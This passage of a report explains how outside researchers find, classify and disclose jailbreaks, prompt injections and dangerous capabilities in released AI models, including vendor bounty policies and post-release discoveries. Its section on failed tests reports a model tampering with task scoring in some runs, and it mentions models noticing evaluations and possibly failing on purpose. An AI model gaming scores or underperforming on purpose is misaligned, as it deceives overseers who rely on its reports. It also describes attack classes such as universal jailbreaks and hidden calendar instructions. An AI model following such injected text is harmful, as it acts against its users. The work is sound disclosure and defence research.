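# How outside researchers find and report jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities in released AI models

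## Background: released models, their safeguards and the people who test them

Companies that train AI models test them before release, but people outside those companies continue to find problems afterwards. Some of these problems are jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its developer's protections against harmful use. Others are dangerous capabilities, things the model can do that could cause serious harm and that the developer may have missed or underestimated. Outside researchers are the people who find these problems without working for the developer as staff or under contract. They include academics, security professionals, employees of other companies and hobbyists. How much they can see, and how much the developer can do about what they report, depends first on the form in which the developer released the model.

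### From chat product to open weights

Most people use a model through a chat product, a website or app that the developer runs. Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. In all these cases the model stays on servers, and users never hold a copy. A developer can instead publish the weights, the numerical parameters that training produced. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machine and alter it.

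A tester with only the chat product types prompts by hand. With an API, the same person can write a script that sends thousands of variations and counts how often each one works. With the weights, the tester can also examine the model's internal computations, without the developer seeing. A company that hosts its model can read the traffic, change the safeguards for every user at once, or switch the model off. None of these measures works for published weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hosting sites can take a model down but copies survive elsewhere, that users don't have to install a corrected version, and that further training can remove the safeguards. They put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the problem affects capable models too.

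A developer can also release one model in two versions at once. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company kept this division for the 5.1 versions in September. A jailbreak of the public version is therefore worrying to the extent that it gives an ordinary user the abilities of the restricted one.

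### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers use several together so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. They call this defence in depth.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which shapes the model itself. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. Developers then construct attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. Bengio and colleagues note that this method needs concrete examples of a failure before it can correct it, so developers keep reacting to attacks that somebody else has already invented. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the company's July release, reports results for the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no other protection in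 place. On a deliberately hard set of severe biology prompts, it gave a safe response 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor. Sol's failure rate of about one in eighteen is tolerable only if other safeguards catch the unsafe responses.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests to a model and its answers, and block those classified as harmful. OpenAI runs them in two stages. A fast model first flags conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower one then checks whether the answer falls into a prohibited category. For its two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes an answer and pause the output while a second check runs. On difficult test cases, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

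Classifiers miss some harmful requests (false negatives) and block some harmless ones (false positives), and reducing false negatives normally increases false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably innocent requests that the company blocks anyway. When Fable 5's classifiers fire, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic took the same approach to biology. It started with a very broad classifier and began refining it after release, because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model.

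Account monitoring looks for patterns over a longer period, such as forty questions about a toxin in a week, though a single question may mean nothing. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross set thresholds to closer automated review and sometimes to a human, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. Anthropic requires all traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, partly to spot new jailbreaks. This monitoring can also flag outside researchers, because their work consists of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement against misuse can hinder useful safety research.

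Finally, access tiers restrict some capabilities to certain users. A security tester hired by a network's owner to break into it may send a model the same request as someone trying to break in illegally. Anthropic says it expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it can better limit them to people it knows are legitimate. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities for applicants it has vetted, and it continues to monitor those users.

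OpenAI's own automated search found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, and the company tested it on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, almost its normal score, so refusal training had contributed nothing against this attack. With blocking on, it solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none. This is good evidence for layering safeguards, but only against an attack the company already knew about. Safeguards across the industry looked weaker in late 2025, when the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

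### Why testing before release leaves things to find

Outside testers have little time before a release. Four private organisations tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 for a little over a month before it was released. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested them and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy behind it, which ordinary users can't, so its times are a poor guide to how long an ordinary user would take.

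Fable 5 did better in its tests. Participants in an external bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls a brief initial window. Including work by internal staff and government testers, Anthropic puts the total at thousands of hours. But a million users who each spend one minute with a model use it for nearly 17,000 hours. Few of them are looking for flaws, and many who find one will not recognise it, but together they bring languages, professions and unusual purposes that no testing team has. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating a clean test as a sign of low risk, because testers with little access or few resources often miss flaws.

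The sheer volume of use also exposes rare behaviour. Before releasing a model, OpenAI replays a sample of old ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write the last answer. Using this method, it estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns would break OpenAI's harassment policy. A test of 5,000 random conversation turns would most likely contain no such answer, while 100 million turns would contain some 8,600. The method is sensible, but no sample of old conversations, however large, can include what people will attempt only once a stronger model exists.

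Customers also adapt the models they receive, connecting them to databases, browsers and other software or fine-tuning them for new purposes. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The models' scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

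Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may act differently in each, which also complicates testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being under evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop may mean that the newer model recognises tests less often, or only that it mentions them less often.

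### Who does the testing

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) sorts testers by their independence from the developer. First-party testers are the developer's own staff, and second-party testers work under contract with it. Third-party testers, who are the outside researchers in this report, have no contract with the developer.

A company's own staff know the system best and can change it, but the company sets their deadlines and decides what they may publish. Contracted testers, often called red teams, bring skills the company lacks and frequently get privileged access. OpenAI gave its contractors for GPT-5.6 a connection that showed in real time how the classifiers had labelled each message, whereas an outside researcher sees only that an answer has stopped.

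Government institutes such as AISI, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, are harder to place in this scheme. They answer to the public and have nothing to sell to the developer, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. Outside researchers can test a model without an invitation once it is on sale. They choose their own questions and owe the developer no secrecy beyond what its terms of use impose. However, they get no special access and often have no assurance that anyone will read their reports. Longpre and Appel allow for grey areas along the whole range, and some of the most consequential testing happens in them. For example, the researchers whose report led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 worked at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners.

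### The reporting cycle in software

AI developers borrowed their reporting practice from software security, where it took decades to settle. Longpre recalls in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that software companies once "didn’t want to hear about security bugs either". Now a researcher who discovers a vulnerability, a weakness in a program that an attacker could exploit, normally tells the vendor first and in private. The vendor reproduces the problem, then writes and distributes a patch. Users learn what to install from an advisory, the researcher may publish the details, and some vendors pay a reward known as a bug bounty. The vulnerability is listed in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), under an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, which gives vendors, system administrators and scanning tools a common name for it. It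 usually also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging component that became public in December 2021, is CVE-2021-44228 and has the maximum score of 10.

The analogy with software vulnerabilities is useful but loose. A software patch typically replaces faulty lines of code, but jailbreaks don't come from a faulty line, and Anthropic concedes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and fix. Flaws in AI also tend to transfer between companies' models, so reporting one privately to a single company leaves the others exposed. In April 2025 Stanford HAI described a makeshift system in which researchers either emailed the developer and heard nothing more or shamed it on social media.

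### One finding, from discovery to fix

Suppose a hospital IT engineer uses a hosted model to study security in the evenings. One night she words a request oddly, and the model writes attack code that it had refused to write the day before. She repeats the prompt twenty times, and it works fourteen times. She tries the same wording on six other forbidden tasks and it works on one, so the jailbreak is narrow. Then she gives the original task to an older, freely available model, which fails. The technique therefore gives an attacker a capability gain, meaning an ability that existing tools don't provide. Each of these trials may have breached the developer's terms of use, and to the account monitors she looks like any other attacker. She could lose her account, and she can't easily find out whether she could also be sued.

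Next she must decide whom to tell and how much to say. Longpre and Appel recommend a standard form that lists the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policy it violates and how often the bad output appears. She sends the form to the developer and agrees not to publish yet. Two rival models turn out to have the same flaw, and it is unclear whether telling their developers would break that agreement.

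The developer's staff first triage reports, sorting them by validity and urgency, and then reproduce the researcher's result. She considers it serious, but they may judge it a borderline case inside the safety margin, or outside the scope of the bounty, in which case she earns nothing. If they accept it, they have several remedies, each with drawbacks. They can train a classifier on her examples, though this also blocks more innocent requests from programmers. They can retrain the model, which takes longer, or move the capability into a restricted tier. In an extreme case, they or a government can take the model offline. After applying a remedy, they test her prompt again along with variations, since a fix that stops only her exact wording achieves little. When she publishes, other researchers will start from her account, and some will look for a way around the fix.

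If she had found the same flaw in an open-weight model, the developer could have paid her and published a corrected version, but every copy already downloaded would still have the flaw.

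## Which model behaviours count as reportable flaws

The hospital engineer in the example above got a model to write attack code it normally refuses to produce. Some companies would treat what she found as a security vulnerability, some would pass her report to a separate safety team, and others would close it as out of scope. They disagree partly because they took their terms from software security, which has no settled way of handling a product whose makers expect it to be wrong some of the time.

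### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

"Flaw" is the broadest term in use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines it as any condition or behaviour that lets someone breach a written or implied policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) had proposed the word in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* because many reports of bias did not fit the accepted definition of a vulnerability. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. That definition only works if the developer has written down what the model is for, so they also called for fuller model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits. The newer definition also covers implied policies, so a developer can't avoid reports by staying vague.

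Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that an independent auditor verified as free of demographic bias, but that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. The people affected need to know about the bias, even though nobody attacked the model.

"Vulnerability" is a narrower term, which the CVE programme defines as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. This means an attacker can use it to read secret information, make unauthorised changes or stop something from working. AI products can have such vulnerabilities. The catalogue kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes CVE-2024-3303, a weakness in how the code-hosting platform GitLab handled text being passed to a language model. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty.

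The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. A medical chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose for a child is a hazard. If a parent follows the advice and the child falls ill, that is an incident.

Longpre and colleagues give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, a condition that may lead to an incident. The only difference they note is that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. Their form separates the two with a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Other questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing evidence of such material may be a crime, so a reporter who answers yes to that last question is directed to the proper authorities and cannot submit the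 report through the form.

A single mistake usually isn't worth reporting under any of these headings. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. Its users know it will miss some messages, and a report of one missed message, or even of thousands, may lead only to an update of the training data. A report that explains how to get any message past the filter is far more useful. Some failures, however, are unacceptable to a developer even once. Cattell and colleagues leave it to case-by-case judgement to decide where a mistake falls between these extremes.

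### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. For a model with cybersecurity safeguards, a minor jailbreak might get it to look for a simple bug that older models also find. A narrow harmful one might get it to write one kind of ransomware and nothing else. A universal one might get it to help with ransomware, data theft and sabotage of a water plant.

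At the end of June 2026, Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. But whether a jailbreak counts as minor depends on which requests the developer has chosen to block. A company that widens its safety margin blocks more harmless requests, which gives users more chances to find minor jailbreaks. A raw count of jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous a model is.

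"Universal" here means that a jailbreak works across tasks. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities, calls jailbreaks that work across products "systemic". Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one technique that worked on eight companies' services and another that worked on seven, each with almost the same wording throughout. A jailbreak can have either property without the other, for example by working on every model but for only one task.

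### What 264 vendors accept

The best evidence on what companies will accept comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They combined the company lists for nine AI product categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and had 264 vendors after merging duplicates. The sample includes makers of large models and companies that build applications or data tools, but not those that only put a chatbot on their website or sell advice about AI.

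The researchers looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in the standard file where websites publish security contacts, on the main bounty platforms, and through search engines. They found 168 documents, and 48 of them mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They extracted 422 passages from these and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled a random 100 passages, and one then labelled the rest. The two agreed closely on the shared sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The researchers also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes since 2018.

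Of the vendors, 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Model providers did better, with 48% addressing AI in their policies and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no reporting channel, perhaps because outsiders find these products harder to reach and attack.

Policies that do mention AI differ sharply by type of problem. In the table below, prompt injection means planting instructions in material a model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against its user. Model extraction means copying a proprietary model by questioning it.

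| Problem named in the policy | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept problems described by the security rule they break, such as one customer reading another's data, but are much less willing to accept problems described by what the model wrote. Prompt injection and jailbreaking both use text to mislead a model, yet 10 of the 14 policies that name prompt injection accept it, while only 3 of the 11 that name jailbreaking accept jailbreaking. Vendors probably accept prompt injection more often because it has an obvious victim among their customers. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors often accept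 model extraction because it threatens the vendors themselves.

Only 11 of the 168 policies name jailbreaking, so the figures describe the few vendors that mention it and don't show how the others would treat a report. A vendor may still act on a flaw that its policy leaves out. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed a serious prompt injection problem although its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

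Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 proactive. Nine of these actively encourage AI reports and explain what they want, 29 add AI products or attack types to an existing list, and eight direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. Another 115 are silent, with policies that they have not updated for AI. The remaining 103 are restrictive, though only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel of any kind and may never have considered the matter. Some refusals may be short-lived, since Nubank, a digital bank, describes its exclusion of language-model applications as temporary.

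They then compared the policies with 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They linked about 320 of these incidents to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the linked incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give considerable space to model theft and to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model produce errors, though each of those topics accounted for less than a tenth of the incidents.

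Part of this gap comes from the database, which depends on journalists and volunteers. It may miss a security hole that a company fixes quietly, while a chatbot's racist answer makes the news. The incidents also differ greatly in severity, which a simple count doesn't reflect. Still, these biases are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 41% and 5%. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through dedicated reporting and monitoring of use, though they don't ask vendors to include these problems in their bounties.

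### The argument over whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Companies that exclude jailbreaks can cite the traditional definition of a vulnerability. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE numbers (2025) limits vulnerabilities to technical problems that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. A user who gets a model to give forbidden advice hasn't stolen data, altered anyone's files or taken a service offline. CERT evidently reads the term more broadly, since it published the two systemic jailbreaks as a numbered vulnerability note, though it rated them as low in severity on their own. The definition alone therefore doesn't settle whether jailbreaks count, and vendors give four other reasons for excluding them.

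One argument for excluding jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. An early 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excludes harmful or false content that users generate in their own session, but accepts prompt injections that change a victim's account without the victim noticing.

But the victim of misuse is usually a third party who took no part in the chat session, such as someone who opens a phishing email the model wrote. CERT warns that attackers could use the systemic jailbreaks to obtain such emails, as well as malicious code and instructions about weapons. Google already accepts reports of comparable harm elsewhere in the same programme. A way to flood a Google Maps listing with undetected fake reviews qualifies, although the attacker breaks into nobody's account and the people misled are other users.

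Google's staff claim less than the rule suggests. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) write that the impact on users is hard to assess because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and they concede that jailbreaks do real damage. They have a point about the difficulty. Google can find fake reviews on Google Maps, but it may never see a phishing email that its model wrote and someone sent from another company's server. It would have to estimate the harm, as it already does when it grades abuse reports by impact and probability.

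Another objection is that a jailbroken model is behaving as expected, and seven vendors in Piao and colleagues' study gave some version of it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the argument most fully, by comparing a model to a database. When an attacker tricks a website into passing a malicious query to its database, the database works as designed, and the fault lies with the website for failing to check the query. NVIDIA argues that a model given a jailbreak prompt is likewise applying its parameters as trained. It adds that all models are open to such attacks, so a CVE entry for one of them would give users no information they could act on. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately corrupted during training.

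This argument is persuasive for a file of weights but much less so for a chat product. NVIDIA assigns the failure to the application that did not detect or limit the hostile prompt. For a hosted model, the developer runs that application, including the classifiers meant to catch such prompts, so by NVIDIA's reasoning the developer should want the report. The behaviour is expected only in the sense that engineers know such failures happen. Developers train models to refuse these requests, so complying with them is outside the intended design and meets Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw. In its reply to CERT, the Chinese developer DeepSeek classed the finding as a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was an architectural vulnerability, but still promised to keep improving the model's protections.

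Reproducibility is a more practical difficulty, and five vendors excluded problems because of it. Brown and Jaycox describe a reviewer who tries a reported prompt and gets a harmless answer. The reviewer may have made a mistake, the report may be wrong, or the harmful answer may appear only about once in a hundred attempts. Closely related models respond differently, and later tuning can make a problem disappear and then return. Even a clear video of the harmful answer sometimes doesn't help.

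Researchers can deal with inconsistent results by reporting a success rate. An attacker doesn't need a prompt to work every time. If it succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Vendors can set a minimum rate in their rules. In a programme for safety problems, for example, OpenAI (2026) requires that a prompt injection against another person's AI agent work at least half the time. That threshold would be too strict for many jailbreaks, because jailbreakers can retry in private until their account is closed. Some jailbreaks also work consistently, as the two that worked across CERT's list of services show. Reviewers still have to spend time and computing power on repeated trials, but vendors can address that by setting a standard of evidence, without excluding the whole category.

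Finally, vendors argue that nobody can fix jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox write that any model may have an infinite number of them and that full mitigation may be infeasible. OpenAI has argued that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty because they are not separate faults it can fix directly. Anthropic agrees with much of this and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

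However, developers can often stop a particular technique. After Amazon's researchers reported their method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more innocent programming work. Software companies have never eliminated all vulnerabilities either, yet they accept reports of individual ones. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that a problem nobody can fully solve needs severity ratings because companies must decide what to work on first.

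The rest of the objection is mostly about money. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but Brown and Jaycox point out that it is hard to tell when two differently worded jailbreaks are the same one. A company that paid for every variation could end up paying indefinitely. That is a good reason to limit what a bounty covers, for instance to universal jailbreaks, but not to refuse reports of other jailbreaks.

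Leaving jailbreaks out of the CVE catalogue also does less harm than it might seem, because an entry mainly helps system administrators find out what to update, and users of a hosted model have nothing to install. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for any fault on its own servers, whether or not it involves a model. The omission does more harm to other developers, who may have the same weakness and get no notice of it. CERT's note helped by naming the affected services and giving everyone a common reference number.

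### Separate programmes for jailbreaks

Several large developers have responded by handling jailbreaks outside their ordinary security programmes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers in mid-2025 and found that only Anthropic offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, Meta's covered only privacy and security, and the institute listed nothing for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. In mid-2026 Anthropic added a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

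OpenAI opened its public safety bounty in March 2026 for problems that pose a real risk but do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them through private campaigns on particular harms, for which it chooses the subject and selects participants from researchers who apply. Earlier campaigns covered dangerous biology content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI may also reward flaws outside the bounty's listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take a specific step to correct them.

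Google, by contrast, set up a dedicated reward programme for AI in October 2025 that still excluded jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* directs content problems to the feedback button inside each product, which records the model version and the user's context. This deals well with the reproduction problem that Brown and Jaycox described, but it puts a researcher's careful report in the same queue as ordinary complaints. Brown and Jaycox's 2024 article also announced plans for grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks.

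These arrangements are better than refusal, but reporters must classify a finding before they know who will read it. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems and found that their scopes overlapped and were often unclear even after careful reading. OpenAI, for example, had one form for vulnerabilities and another for harmful content, and some problems fitted both. Longpre and colleagues' own form accepts flaws of every type, which are sorted afterwards. This is clearly easier for newcomers but gives recipients more sorting to do.

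### Four hard cases

When a jailbroken model gives an answer that the developer's policy forbids, the safeguard has failed and there is a flaw, even if any chemistry or security textbook covers the same material. But almost no one will reward a report of such an answer. When Google (2023) first published its criteria for AI bugs, it excluded harmful answers already available online, and OpenAI excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. In the draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026, a jailbreak with no capability gain counts as informational only. Anthropic's classifiers are not meant to block textbook security knowledge.

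This seems right, provided that the comparison is with what an attacker could really do using the textbook. A model that also corrects the reader's failed attempts may offer more than the book. The comparison also changes with time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell logging flaw. This would have been a serious result in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

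A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer or customer gives a model before the user's conversation begins. Anthropic publishes its system prompts for Claude and treats their extraction as out of scope. Google's early-2025 rules accepted an extracted prompt only if it contained sensitive information. Both positions follow from the traditional definition of a vulnerability, since extracting a prompt breaches confidentiality only if the prompt contains a secret, such as a password or a customer's details.

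The researcher should first check that the system prompt is real. DeepSeek received a report containing a "system prompt" and told CERT that the model had made it up. Getting the same text in several new sessions is some evidence that it is real, though a model can also repeat something it made up.

The third case is a harmful answer that appears once in a thousand tries. With only one success, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about one in 40,000 and one in 180. Whether the answer matters depends on how much harm it could do. A rude joke at that rate is a tolerable error, like a message that a spam filter misses. Working instructions for a weapon capable of mass casualties are a failure that a developer can't accept even once, and the researcher should report them without waiting for better statistics.

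Most findings fall somewhere between. For these, it matters whether the attacker can recognise the one good answer among 999 bad ones. A program can quickly check a thousand pieces of code by running them, but testing a thousand chemical recipes would take a laboratory and a great deal of time. Anthropic's draft scale therefore gives a lower score for capability gain when an expert must pick out the useful outputs. Account monitoring also has a good chance of detecting someone who sends a thousand suspicious requests.

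The last kind of flaw harms no one until somebody connects the model to tools. In a plain chat window, a model that follows instructions hidden in a calendar entry may only produce an odd summary. But OODA Loop, a technology news site, reports that a Google Calendar event with hidden instructions could make a model connected to a home's controls open the smart shutters and turn off the lights. The same weakness was already a hazard in the chat window, because it could foreseeably lead to an incident, and it became a vulnerability once an attacker could use it to act on someone else's property.

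NVIDIA would assign the fault to the application that gave the model control of the house without adequate checks. Fixing the application is probably quickest, but other applications built on the same model may have the same weakness, and only the model's developer can reduce it for all of them. The finder therefore has reason to tell both companies, but may not know which model the application uses. Piao and colleagues propose that application vendors either forward such reports to the model's developer or publish which AI services they depend on.

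## Dangerous capabilities that come to light after release

A jailbreak shows that a safeguard has failed, but the developer may have built that safeguard because it knew what the model could do. Outside researchers also find dangerous capabilities that the developer missed or underestimated. The model may have no safeguard against these, because nobody at the company thought it needed one.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, illustrates the difference between a jailbreak and a capability discovered after release. Using detailed questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI (2025) tested an internal version of o3 that it had trained to answer even unsafe requests. That version scored above 20% on each of the five stages the questions covered, while the versions intended for release refused all questions about operational planning. Anyone who later got past those refusals would have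 found a jailbreak, but OpenAI already knew roughly what the model could do without them. Within days of the release, users also noticed that o3 could often work out where a photograph was taken. They needed no jailbreak for that, and it was unclear whether the ability needed a safeguard at all.

### Why a failed test proves little

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have prompted it in the right way, given it the right tools or let it work for long enough. Trying another method can raise the best score so far but can't lower it. OpenAI described its o3 results as a lower bound, and said that better prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolding could bring out more capability. Scaffolding, or agent software, is the program around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through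 a task in many steps.

Elicitation is testers' term for the search for a model's best performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends roughly as much elicitation as a motivated attacker would do. Otherwise, someone may discover a new technique after release and show that the model was released with too few safeguards. But the paper also acknowledges that a score can always be improved, so testers have no obvious stopping point. Developers' published plans don't settle how much elicitation is enough either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for how it allows for later improvements, because the developer mentioned a safety buffer without explaining how it chose the buffer's size.

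The lower-bound argument assumes that the successes are genuine. A model with web access may look up the answers to a published test, which OpenAI acknowledges would inflate the model's scores. Models also cheat, and METR, a non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks, found that o3 had tampered with the scoring of one programming task in 5 of 24 runs. METR counted such runs as failures. A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. METR saw no sign of this in o3's answers but warned that the answers wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

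### What more computing time reveals

AISI has measured one of these effects, the gain from longer runs. To keep costs down, testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model processes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, describes raising those caps on hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

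Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. The total increase could move a model from one risk category to another.

The effect is larger for newer models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses it as a time horizon. Here, that means the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure involves some extrapolation because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a human 12 hours.

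A run at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is still expensive because evaluators must run many tasks many times. An attacker with one target doesn't have to, and can easily afford a longer run than the developer's testers used.

The finding doesn't hold for every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra time helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Late discoveries are therefore more likely in hacking than in medical advice.

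### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI's system card for o3, dated 16 April 2025, described image tests for sexual and self-harm content, for identifying people and for unfounded guesses about them, but no test of whether the model could work out where a photo was taken. Two days later, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reported that users were posting examples of ChatGPT doing this successfully. The site's staff tried eight of their own pictures and counted five answers as right, including one that was a mile off, though ChatGPT sounded just as sure when it was wrong.

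Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this more carefully in *Doxing via the Lens*. They took 500 photographs in California, many of them staged selfies or pictures of private homes, and asked 13 models for the address. They compared the models with 268 paid online workers who could search the internet but had little experience of the task. An answer counted as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the true location, the distance that California's privacy law uses. With one guess per picture, o3 was precise for 14.7% of the photographs and the workers for 6.0%. The median error was 37 kilometres for the workers and 5.5 kilometres for o3, counting only the pictures for which o3 gave an address.

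The same study makes the discovery look less novel. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, located 13.8% of the photographs precisely, almost as many as o3. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13%. When the researchers changed the prompt, it gave one for about three-quarters of the pictures it had left unanswered, and located 11.6% of those pictures precisely. Much of the ability was probably available about five months before users noticed it in o3, but nobody had used a prompt that brought it out.

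Skilled people could already work out where a photo was taken. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a strong player of the location-guessing game. o3 won narrowly on points, though Patterson guessed better in three of the rounds. The model was much more useful to a stalker without Patterson's skill than to one with it.

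OpenAI defended the ability in a statement quoted by PetaPixel, pointing to uses in accessibility and emergency response. It said it trained its models to refuse requests for private information and monitored for abuse. A month later, the company demonstrated o3's geospatial skills, and its representative said it was in the "very, very early stages of figuring out what these models can do", according to Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025). GPT-5, released that August, did better than o3 in Luo and colleagues' test, locating 17.4% of photographs precisely. In October 2026, *Not Where You Think* still treated inferring locations from photographs as a privacy risk of current models.

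### Hacking with o3 and GPT-5

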